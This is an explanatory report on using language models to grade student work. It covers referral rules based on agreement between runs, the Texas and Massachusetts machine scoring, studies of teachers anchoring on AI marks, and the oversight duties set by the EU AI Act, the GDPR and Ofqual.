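A threshold of eight gives the class about as many wrong marks as if people had marked everything, with a fifth of the work. Requiring all ten runs to agree gives fewer wrong marks than people alone, but it still leaves 18, because all ten runs gave the same wrong mark on those answers.

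The 5% is also optimistic, since answers that split a model's runs are often hard for people too. If people got 15% of the 200 referred answers wrong and 2.5% of the other 800, they would still make 50 errors when marking everything, but the threshold of eight would leave 72.

The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong mark is than an extra reading. If a wrong mark is 20 times worse, a person should read any answer with more than a 5% chance of being marked wrongly. In this class, that means accepting only the unanimous marks.

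### The Amsterdam study

*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the University of Amsterdam, tested such a rule on answers from 46 graduate students in an introductory programming course for psychologists. The students answered 130 questions over five assignments, and each answer could earn from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b) marked every answer 20 times. Four of the researchers also marked the answers, though one covered only two assignments. The mark that most of these researchers gave counted as correct.

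The researchers used the first assignment to choose a threshold of 70% agreement, then applied it to the other four. They chose it with a measure called F1, which counts a missed error and a needless referral as equally bad. For the invented class above, choosing by F1 would give the threshold of eight and leave 42 wrong marks unread. Equal weighting may suit homework, but in a high-stakes exam a missed error is surely worse than a needless referral.

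For each referred answer, the researchers replaced the model's mark with the existing mark of a randomly chosen human grader, so nobody had to mark the answer again. They then worked out each student's grade on the Dutch ten-point scale and checked whether it fell within the range of grades from the human markings.

| Method, assignments 2 to 5 | Grades within the human range | Largest distance outside it | Human time saved |
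|---|---|---|---|
| Three models pooled, no referral | 26–56% | 3.2 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b with referral | 52–80% | 1.4 | 78–87% |
| Three models pooled, with referral | 85–91% | 0.4 | 26–58% |

Referral prevented the worst outcomes. Without it, one student would have received a grade more than three points too low. But the method that came close to human grading saved much less time than the 40% to 90% reported in the study's abstract. It had saved 83% to 88% on the first assignment, so a department can't assume that coverage measured on one assignment will hold for the next. For the single models, the same threshold was too low on the later assignments and let many wrong marks through.

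The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the pooled method still needed 42% to 74% of the usual human time. A good part of each grade therefore came from the same people whose marks defined the acceptable range.

Korthals and colleagues later added GPT-5, a much stronger model, and had it mark each answer on the last four assignments seven times. They also pooled its marks with those of two weaker models, Codestral 25.01 and Llama 3.3 70B. This time they compared overall course grades.

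| Method | Students within the human range, of 46 | Human time saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 34 | 100% |
| GPT-5 with referral | 40 | 93% |
| Three models pooled, with referral | 44 | About 40% |

From this, they suggest that large reasoning models "might eliminate the need for human oversight of LLM grading entirely". No student's course grade from a single GPT-5 run was more than half a point outside the range given by human graders. Another human grader's grades would sometimes fall outside that range too, and newer models may well do better than GPT-5.

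Even so, the results don't support removing people altogether. One run of GPT-5 put 12 of the 46 students outside the range, even though each course grade was an average over dozens of answers, which let many errors cancel out. Fewer errors would cancel out in a short exam. Referring answers to a human also improved GPT-5's accuracy very little, because its runs mostly agreed with one another whether or not the mark was right.

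Adding the weaker models made the unreferred marks much worse, with only 11 students in range. The pooled method overtook GPT-5 because its models disagreed more often, so far more answers went to people. The comparison didn't hold the amount of human work constant, so it can't show whether disagreement between models identified GPT-5's errors or whether extra human marking of any answers would have helped as much.

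### Errors that repeat

Why agreement between runs misses some errors is easy to see if a model's error is split into two parts. For answer $i$ on run $j$, let

$$m_{ij}=t_i+b_i+e_{ij}$$

where $t_i$ is the deserved mark, $b_i$ is the error the model makes on that answer every time, and $e_{ij}$ is noise that changes from run to run. The difference between two runs is

$$m_{i1}-m_{i2}=e_{i1}-e_{i2}$$

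and $b_i$ has dropped out. However many times the model marks the answer, the spread of its marks contains no information about the repeated error.

Averaging several runs doesn't remove the errors a model repeats on every run. If those errors have a standard deviation of 3 marks and the random noise between runs has a standard deviation of 2, the typical error is 3.6 marks for a single run and 3.0 for the average of 20 runs. A steadier model, with noise of only 0.5, also has a typical error of 3.0, but its runs almost always agree. A rule that sends answers to a human when runs disagree would therefore accept nearly all its marks. As models become more stable, such a rule finds fewer of the errors that remain.

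The Amsterdam course provides a likely example of a repeated error. One rubric told graders to deduct a point if the student did not "explicitly" mention division by zero. GPT-4o often deducted the point from students who wrote some version of "you cannot divide by 0", and 45% of the marks on that question were wrong. After the researchers reworded the rubric to accept any mention of the idea, the share fell to 14%, though different models did the marking. An agreement check will not catch a model that makes this deduction every time, but a person who reads a few answers to each question probably will.

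Comparing different models can reveal an error that one model keeps making, if the others don't make it too. But in the psychology study, the three companies' models made many of the same repeated errors.

### Double marking by machine in Singapore

*Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) describes a system whose checks go beyond repeated marking. The system marks primary-school mathematics for Geniebook, a Singaporean education company that employs two of the three researchers. It splits the work among six "agents", which are separate requests to OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, each with its own instructions.

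The first agent copies out the marking guidelines that apply to the question, and the second turns the official solution into a rubric. Two markers then score the answer independently, judging whether the value, the unit and the format are right. If they differ on any of these, even when their totals match, an arbitrator picks one marking and cites the rule that the other broke. The last agent reads everything and labels the mark high or low confidence, with instructions to choose low if any credible doubt remains. Teachers can then concentrate on the low-confidence marks.

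The researchers tested the system on 2,000 typed answers, 500 for each size of question. Teachers had marked every answer twice, and a senior teacher had verified the correct mark. The table compares the system's marks with those teachers gave in their ordinary work.

| Question worth | System gave the correct mark | Teachers gave the correct mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mark | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| 2 marks | 93.0% | 92.2% |
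| 3 marks | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| 4 marks | 84.0% | 72.2% |

The lead on four-mark questions probably isn't all due to better judgement. The teachers gave some credit to 60% of the answers that deserved none, and according to the study, this may be because they were using the rubric differently. The company's scheme is also unusual because, unlike Singapore's national primary exam, it gives full marks for a correct final answer with no working.

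Some of the full system's accuracy came from o3 itself. With a single prompt that asked it to reason first, o3 gave the correct mark on 81.3% of the questions worth two to four marks, compared with 87.8% for the full system. The two were equally accurate on one-mark questions. The full system cost about 3.5 cents per answer, compared with 1.7 cents for the single prompt.

Uma and colleagues also traced about 41% of the wrong marks to the agent that writes the rubric, mostly because it gave marks to the wrong steps of a multi-step solution. Both markers use that rubric, so they can give the same wrong mark, and the answer then never goes to the arbitrator. A teacher could address these errors directly by checking the rubric once per question, which would take little effort.

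The study doesn't report what share of answers the system marked with high confidence, or how often those marks were wrong. A school would need both figures before letting those marks stand without a human reading them. Some high-confidence marks were wrong, and the researchers used examples of them in a later test with teachers.

### Other reasons to refer an answer

Agreement is only one possible trigger, and each trigger finds a different kind of error.

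| Trigger | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one model disagree | Noise | Errors the model repeats |
| Different models disagree | Errors that some of the models don't share | Errors they all share |
| Random sample | Errors of every kind, and how common they are | Most individual errors |
| Mark near a grade boundary | Small errors that change a grade | Large errors that land inside another grade |
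| Unusual answer | Misread pages, odd formats, answers unlike those the system has handled | Ordinary-looking answers with a wrong mark |
| Appeal | Low marks that a student questions | Marks that are too high, and students who don't ask |

Checking a random sample of accepted marks gives an estimate of their error rate, as it does for scripts that a second grader didn't flag. In a small course, this shows only roughly how well the rule works, since four errors in a sample of 80 would fit a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 12%. In a national exam, the rate can be measured precisely, and separately for different groups of students.

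Boundary checks suit an exam with a single pass mark. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 4 marks, a script it places 4 marks above the pass mark has about a 16% chance of deserving to fail. A human examiner who read every script within 4 marks of the pass mark would catch most of the doubtful results. But British degree classes are only ten marks wide, so the same rule would refer about four fifths of the scripts. Compression of marks toward the middle causes another problem, because a check on marks from 68 to 72 would miss a First that the model had marked at 64.

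### Texas

Texas has used referral on a very large scale in its state tests, known as STAAR, which include short written answers and essays. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an automated engine scores every English-language answer first, and at least 25% then go to people. The human scorers don't see the engine's score, and their score counts instead. People score all the answers to the Spanish-language tests.

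The state's contractor, Cambium Assessment, trains the engine separately for each question to reproduce human scores from measures of spelling, grammar, sentence variety and meaning, rather than giving a rubric to a general-purpose language model. The description doesn't cover how the engine measures meaning, so that step may involve a language model. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and testified for the state in a lawsuit over them, said it was "absolutely not the case" that people were casually putting answers into ChatGPT, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

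Letting the model mark first saves a lot of labour. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* counts 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts that spring, of which 28.2% went to human scorers under three rules.

| Reason for referral | Answers | Share of all answers |
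|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual words, scores or patterns | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |

Texas calculates confidence differently from the Amsterdam study. A second statistical model, trained on answers that people had scored, predicts whether the engine's score will match the human one. It can therefore detect some repeated errors, if they produce a recognisable pattern in the engine's output. The rule sends roughly the least confident tenth of answers to a human. Cambium retrained the engine during the test period and applied the rule to both versions, which together referred 16.4% of answers. If both had flagged the same answers, the figure would have stayed near 10%, so a low-confidence label depends partly on the engine version, not just the answer.

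The agency concludes that the scoring was accurate, reliable and fair, and that every question met its standards on the random sample. That sample appears to include answers used to retrain the engine, which would somewhat inflate the results. The report also evaluates the engine on answers kept out of the retraining, which is a fairer test.

Fixed rules give some answers a zero without a person seeing them. For essays, these include answers of eight words or fewer and answers with at least 80% of their text copied from the passage or the question. In grade 3, where pupils are about eight or nine, these two rules gave 15% of essays a zero. The random sample covered only 8.5% of grade 3 essays instead of 10%, so it seems to leave these essays out too. Most of these zeros are probably right, but if a rule gives a zero wrongly, only an appeal is likely to reveal it.

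A district can ask for a person to rescore an answer, for itself or for a parent, and pays a fee unless the score changes. Dallas asked for thousands of tests to be rescored, and about a third went up. This shows that many low scores had passed through the referral rules, though, as with England's reviews of marking, it doesn't show the error rate for all tests. The fee also makes appeals harder for a parent in a small district than for a large district.

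### Massachusetts

In 2025, machine scoring gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests, Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state education department blamed a temporary technical issue and said the errors affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. It isn't clear whether the scoring engine was a language model, so the case is evidence about checking machine marks in general.

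A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, when districts could review preliminary results and report discrepancies. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays*, three essays there had wrong scores. One was off by one point and another by two, while the third had received 0 out of 7 and earned 6 on rereading. Cognia, the state's testing contractor, then rescored the affected essays, rechecked random batches, and resolved the issue by early August.

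This check worked because the teacher had the essays as well as the scores. Anyone who reads a competent essay can see that a zero is wrong, but the teacher would probably not have noticed a 5 that should have been a 4.

Random sampling might have caught the fault earlier, depending on how the state used it. *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, written by a critic, says that people look at only 10% of the essays. If that 10% was a random sample, it should have included about 140 of the 1,400. Even if all 140 scores had been off by 6 points, they would have raised the average gap between human and machine scores by only about a hundredth of a point, which nobody would notice in a daily report of average agreement. A list of the largest individual gaps would have put those essays at the top.

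## How human reviewers respond to a machine's mark

Sending an answer to a human reviewer improves the mark only if the reviewer notices a mistake in the machine's mark and corrects it. Texas hides the machine's score from its scorers, but other systems show the reviewer the machine's mark and comments alongside the answer, because confirming a mark takes less time than producing one.

Anchoring and automation bias can both spoil this kind of review. Anchoring means staying close to a number one has already seen, whatever its source. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) describes how automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong suggestion or miss a problem that the machine did not point out. For instance, if a model comments at length on an essay's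 structure, the reviewer may look less closely at its evidence.

### An experiment with 1,339 teachers

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how teachers in Greece respond to a wrong mark. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and then entered the mark they thought it deserved. Some saw work with four of five parts correct, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw work with only one part correct, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Because the researchers had chosen the mark themselves, the experiment measured the effect of the label, not the quality of any particular AI.

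The reviewing task was very easy, because a list beside the work stated which of the five parts were correct and the teachers only had to count them. The table shows how far their marks were from the fair mark on average.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

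A teacher who counted the correct parts would have a distance of 0, and one who left the 5 unchanged would have a distance of 3. On average, the teachers removed only about half of the error from the harsh mark and less than that from the lenient one. For the harsh mark, the average distance of 1.39 is what would result if 46% of teachers had left the 5 unchanged and the rest had given an 8.

Goulas and colleagues conclude that the suggested mark strongly shifted teachers' marks towards it under both labels. The experiment had no group that marked the work without a suggestion, so part of the gap between the teachers' marks and the marks the answers deserved may have another cause. A teacher who gives some credit for effort, for example, would probably have given the weak answer more than 2 anyway. But generosity can't explain why the marks for the good answer were too low, so anchoring seems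 the most likely explanation for much of the gap.

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when it carried the AI label. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the label added an estimated 0.30 points to the distance. That is 22% of the 1.39 points that remained under the colleague label, and it is the study's headline figure. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted effect runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the label probably mattered, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

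For the lenient mark, the label made no statistically significant difference. However, the interval for its effect runs from −0.63 to 0.41, wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for the harsh mark. A combined analysis gives better evidence that direction matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and lenient cases. Whichever label they saw, though, the teachers ended up further from the fair mark in the lenient case than in the harsh one.

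The label also mattered much less than the suggested mark. Teachers who believed a colleague had given the harsh mark were still off by 1.39 points on average, so hiding that a mark came from a machine would solve only a small part of the problem.

### Does strictness look like competence?

After entering their mark, the teachers rated the supposed grader on five qualities, including ability, fairness and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues estimated how much of the label's effect on the harsh mark each quality could explain. Perceived ability accounted for about 73% and perceived responsibility about 47%. These shares total more than 100% because the researchers analysed each quality separately and the ratings overlap. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

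The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the effect. A teacher who had just left the 5 in place might call the grader competent to justify that decision. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. It is therefore hard to see how a higher opinion of the AI's ability made them defer to it more. Goulas and colleagues call this analysis suggestive.

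The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Among the other teachers, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes younger, more qualified and more technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The analysis doesn't quite show this, because it compares each group's response to the AI with its response to a colleague. A group that corrected colleagues unusually well could therefore show a large effect even if it also corrected the AI fairly well. Some of the groups' intervals also overlap, so this evidence doesn't justify choosing reviewers by age.

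Each teacher reviewed one exercise in a survey that took about seven minutes, and no student's result depended on it. Teachers might check more carefully when a real student could fail. They might check less carefully on the 200th script of the week, without a list of which parts are right. A real grading tool would also give reasons for its mark, which could expose a mistake or make it more convincing.

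Two further trials could answer some of these questions. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered plan for an experiment with about 1,500 teachers. Some would see no suggested mark, some an AI mark, and some an AI mark with background on the task and a one-sentence reason. Comparing the others with the group that sees no suggestion would show how much of the remaining error comes from anchoring. Some of the AI marks would be deliberately wrong, so the trial could also show whether a reason helps teachers tell good marks from bad ones.

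*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a larger planned trial in which 3,000 teachers mark a real handwritten script. The researchers vary the student's name on identical work to see whether it affects the mark. A third of the teachers work alone, a third have an ordinary chatbot, and a third have an assistant that gives either fair or harsh guidance. Harsh guidance might lower all students' marks equally, or it might lower them more for students the teacher already doubted. The trial was due to end in July 2026, but neither registry entry lists any results.

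### Reviewers who scored first

In the Greek experiment, teachers saw the suggested mark before they had decided on their own. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), reviewers scored first. They judged teaching videos, not students' work, but the task was similar. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten aspects, from 1 to 5. They then saw scores and reasons from a system built on Gemini 3 Flash, stated how far they agreed with each of its scores, and could revise their own.

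The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. The reviewers clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They disagreed with 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

If reviewers did equally well on 1,000 machine marks, 50 of them badly wrong, they would object to 22 of the bad marks, miss the other 28, and also object to 95 good marks. In practice they may catch fewer errors, because even the smallest planted error covered half of the five-point scale, and ordinary marking errors are usually smaller.

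Reviewers seldom moved their own scores towards the AI's errors. When the AI's score was a planted error, they revised 21% of their own scores, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the false score and away from the right one. Dong and colleagues observe that reviewers often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own, usually because their own score was already on record and they had no need to. Where the machine's mark stands unless someone changes it, however, a reviewer who has doubts but does nothing leaves the error in place.

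Seeing the AI's unaltered scores may also have helped. The reviewers' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but no group scored the videos again without the AI, so a second look alone might have produced some of the improvement. The researcher who decided which scores were correct had also read the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against the reviewers' own combined first scores.

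One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. The AI detected the error, but none of the 12 reviewers did, and one admitted not knowing enough biology to judge. Even a careful reviewer could do little to check the AI's biology without knowing the subject.

### The Jisc trial

Staff at British universities and colleges ran into these problems in their daily work. Jisc, a non-profit that provides digital services to these institutions, ran a year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback from autumn 2025. According to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*, staff and students from 38 institutions took part in the strand that used three specialised tools, Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. Another strand used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.

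Jisc set few rules, but it required human oversight wherever AI marked students' work or gave feedback on it. It also required institutions to tell students about the marking (Times Higher Education, *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’*, 2026). Some institutions let students opt out, and others used the tools only on old work.

Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes two difficulties with having educators review AI feedback. One is "unintentional steering", in which an educator reads feedback that looks complete and begins to see the work the same way the AI did. The other is minimal checking, in which the educator glances at the work and the feedback and then clicks "next".

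Jisc at first put minimal checking down to a lack of diligence, but then found a more reasonable cause. Institutions had joined the pilot to reduce workload, and a tool can do that only if staff trust it with part of the job. Staff who have to read every answer and comment closely may wonder why they are using AI at all. Tom Moule, who works on AI at Jisc, told Times Higher Education that extra oversight reduces the time saved. Until someone resolves that tension, he expects AI to have little place in assessments that count towards a qualification.

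The pilot's early findings came from group sessions, forms and interviews, which can show that staff recognised these problems but not how often anyone approved a mark without reading the work. The findings also apply only partly to language models, because Graide doesn't use one. It learns from the comments an educator has already written and suggests them again for similar work, so the educator mostly checks whether the suggestions match their earlier judgement.

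Accounts of the pilot differ in how optimistic they are about saving time. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reported that AI marking might not save academics any time in the long run. In it, Moule suggested that academics might instead give richer and faster feedback for the same effort. Jisc believes a well-designed process can combine real oversight with time savings, but gives no figures for either.

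On 3 November 2026, Jisc published a report bringing the evidence together. According to Student Voice AI, a company that analyses student surveys, the report found AI most useful for limited tasks such as expanding an educator's notes and organising feedback (*Jisc's pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback*, 2026). In these uses, the educator still judges the work and the AI does much of the writing.

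### How much time review can save

Some studies report far larger savings. Ersozlu and colleagues had six assessors at an Australian university mark portfolios in which trainee teachers document their lessons and their pupils' work. Each assessor marked one portfolio without AI, taking 79 minutes on average, and then marked another in about 13 minutes with a tool based on GPT-4, which linked passages to the marking criteria and drafted feedback.

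The assessors had practised on the first portfolio, and the second was different and may have been easier to mark. The times with AI are approximate. One assessor is listed as taking 175 minutes without AI, although the schedule allowed 90 minutes for the task. Without that assessor's times, the averages are still 60 minutes without AI and 11 with it, so the assessors very probably did work faster with AI.

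It is less clear that the assessors reviewed the portfolios properly. They normally spend three to four hours on each one in this programme. The process required them to form their own judgement first and then check the tool's claims against the portfolio, and 13 minutes leaves little time for both. The assessors said they had saved time on writing, not on examining the evidence. Their feedback covered an average of 6.8 of the seven professional standards, up from 5.3, and a larger share of it cited evidence. But the study planted no errors and had no agreed correct marks, so it can't show whether the assessors would have noticed a wrong suggestion.

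How much time a model can save a marker depends on how the marker's time divides between reading and writing. Suppose an instructor spends 20 minutes on an essay, with 10 for reading, two for choosing a mark and eight for writing comments. If a model drafts the comments and the instructor checks and edits them in four minutes, the essay takes 16 minutes, a saving of 20%. Saving 80% would leave only four minutes, which isn't enough to read the essay. In many exams the marker records only a number, so a marker who still reads the whole essay saves almost no time.

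This may be why Jisc favours formative work, which helps students improve but doesn't count towards their grade. Detailed comments matter most there, and a wrong judgement does less harm. Even then, the saving may be smaller for the best reviewers. *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (2025) describes research, not specific to marking, in which people with more expertise put more mental effort into using AI because they questioned and reworked its output.

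### Designs that could keep review real

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have the instructor mark before seeing the model's mark, as in the second-grader arrangement. Jisc recommends a version in which the educator first reads the work and makes notes, then uses the notes to question the AI's draft. Queen Mary University of London's *EduMark AI* reports that educators there and an AI system marked the same anonymised work at the same time. The portfolio and video studies also asked for a human judgement first, but neither had a comparison group that saw the AI's output from the start. The low rate of misleading revisions in the video study is encouraging, but nobody has yet measured how much of it came from asking for the human judgement first.

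An instructor who marks before seeing any model output takes as long as in ordinary marking, so any time saved has to come from the comments. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes that the instructor enter a mark and a model then explain it. The model never suggests a mark, so it can't anchor the instructor's. However, a model asked to explain a 5 will probably justify the 5 even if the answer deserved an 8, and the student would then receive a mistaken mark with a persuasive justification. It would be safer to have the model assess the answer before it is given the instructor's mark.

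Planted errors can measure how well reviewers check, much as English exam boards use pre-marked answers to monitor examiners. Dong and colleagues measured checking this way, but they kept the planting secret, so their study did not test whether reviewers check more carefully when they know that some marks are false. A department would need many planted errors to judge any one reviewer. If a reviewer caught 11 out of 25, their true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 65%. The errors should include marks that are too high as well as too low, and the software has to restore the real marks before students see them.

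Ersozlu and colleagues asked assessors to explain their reasoning when they disagreed with the AI. This leaves a useful record, but a tired reviewer can avoid the extra work by accepting the mark. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove that incentive. A reviewer who accepts a 5 could, for example, point to the passage that lost the other marks. None of these studies tested asking reviewers why they accepted a mark, and reviewers might just copy the model's explanation.

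Training is also only a proposal so far. The Greek experiment's research team is developing a course for teachers on checking AI marks. Megalokonomou argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and they also need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The video study supports her to some extent, since its reviewers received a warning and still missed more than half of the planted errors.

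Protected time is the simplest of these measures, and none of the studies tested it. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word essay takes eight minutes to read. If the marking software records that a reviewer approved one after 40 seconds, that reviewer can't have read it, although a longer time on screen doesn't prove that they did. Just reading 300 such essays takes 40 hours, which a department would have to set aside before marking begins.

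## What law, regulators and testing standards require of human oversight

The law partly determines whether approving an essay after 40 seconds counts as human oversight. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the harm their intended use could do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own. In England, the exam regulator requires human judgement in marking, and universities rely on a rule that protects an academic's judgement from most complaints.

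### Grading under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists evaluating learning outcomes, at any level of education, as a high-risk use. Companies may sell such systems only if they meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this category to assessment that counts towards a final result. That includes a weekly quiz worth 5% of the course grade but not practice exercises. A learning assistant meant for practice becomes high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades.

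A system's category depends on what it is for, so the same requirements apply whether it sets marks alone or a teacher approves them.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. That is a modest demand, because the reviewers of teaching videos knew that the AI could be wrong and still missed more than half of the planted errors. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen, but the word "effectively" gives a court some room to ask whether reviewers catch mistakes.

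The organisation that uses the system has its own duties under Article 26. A university would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A marker who has two days to approve 300 essays hardly has that support, even with the authority to change marks. The university would also have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell students that it uses the system in decisions about them. Under Article 86, a student seriously harmed by such a decision can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

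A university that lets lecturers mark exams with a general chatbot may take on more duties than one that buys a specialist tool. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, points out that under Article 25, an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The university would then be responsible for the design of a system it did not build.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. The new date for education is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

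### When checking a teacher's marking is exempt

Some tools that deal with grades are not classed as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects deviations from past patterns of decisions, or does preparatory work. Recital 53, part of the Act's preamble, illustrates detecting deviations with a system that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading pattern. A tool that only checks past grading is therefore exempt if a person properly reviews whatever it flags.

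The European Commission's web page of examples, *Education and vocational training*, describes a tool that compares an instructor's grades with their past grading. If an instructor has always given high grades for a certain assignment and suddenly gives low grades to a group who completed it in the same way, the tool flags the change. A person then investigates and may adjust the grades.

A model used as a second grader goes further, because it reads each answer and produces its own mark. The Commission's draft guidelines allow an exempt tool to compare a finished decision with earlier ones, but not to work out criteria from them and propose a new assessment. The exemption for improving finished human work probably doesn't cover a second grader either. The guidelines accept tools that flag errors in such work, but only if the improvement doesn't change anyone's legal position, which a corrected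 mark can do by turning a fail into a pass.

Systems that profile people cannot use any of these exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance. A model that marks a student's exam plausibly does that. A checker could also lose its exemption if a school used it to appraise teachers.

The table applies the draft guidelines to several tools used on work that counts towards a grade.

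| What the tool does | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Averages the marks that teachers have given | Exempt |
| Flags a teacher whose marks depart from their own earlier pattern | Exempt |
| Flags similar answers that got different marks, without suggesting a mark | Probably exempt |
| Marks every answer and flags large gaps from the teacher's marks | Probably high-risk |
| Proposes a mark for the teacher to approve | High-risk |

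The third row is an inference from the Commission's example. A tool has to compare students' work as well as their marks to notice that they completed an assignment "in the same manner". A department could use such a tool to find many inconsistencies without taking on the high-risk duties, but the tool would miss a mistake that the instructor made on every script, which a second grader might catch.

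The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. A European university that uses a model as a second grader on exams would still be wise to plan for the high-risk duties. Those duties should be easier to meet when the model marks second, because the instructor has already read and marked every answer.

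### Decisions made without a person

The GDPR already applies, and the AI Act leaves it in place (see the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that exam answers are personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Failing a degree would surely qualify, but a mark on one homework exercise probably wouldn't.

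Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must have safeguards, such as the chance to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. Consent is a weak basis for automated exam marking, because a student who needs the degree can hardly refuse unless the university also offers human marking.

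European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person merely signs it off. They ask for meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. It held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding on a loan. If courts apply this reasoning to exams, a model's mark could count as an automated decision when examiners nearly always adopt it, even if an examiner signs off every mark.

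The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. It has to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, which could matter for a nursing student's essay about their own illness. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it.

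Article 22 of the GDPR contains no mention of a right to an explanation, although OpRaise advises universities that it gives students one. Other parts of the GDPR entitle people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision, and in the UK the new safeguards add a duty to inform them.

Neither the EU nor the UK rules set a minimum for how long a reviewer must spend or how much they must read. Whether human involvement was meaningful is even harder to judge when a model refers only some answers to a person. If the model's marks stand on 80% of the answers, nobody took part in those marks, but a person marked the rest and an exam board may have confirmed the final grade. If the board saw only a list of totals, it is hard to see how its approval was meaningful for a student who failed because of the model's marks.

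### Ofqual's rule on sole markers

Ofqual is stricter than UK data protection law about the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs, A levels and many vocational awards. It told exam boards in September 2023 that AI may not be the sole marker, according to Tes' *Exams*. Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*.

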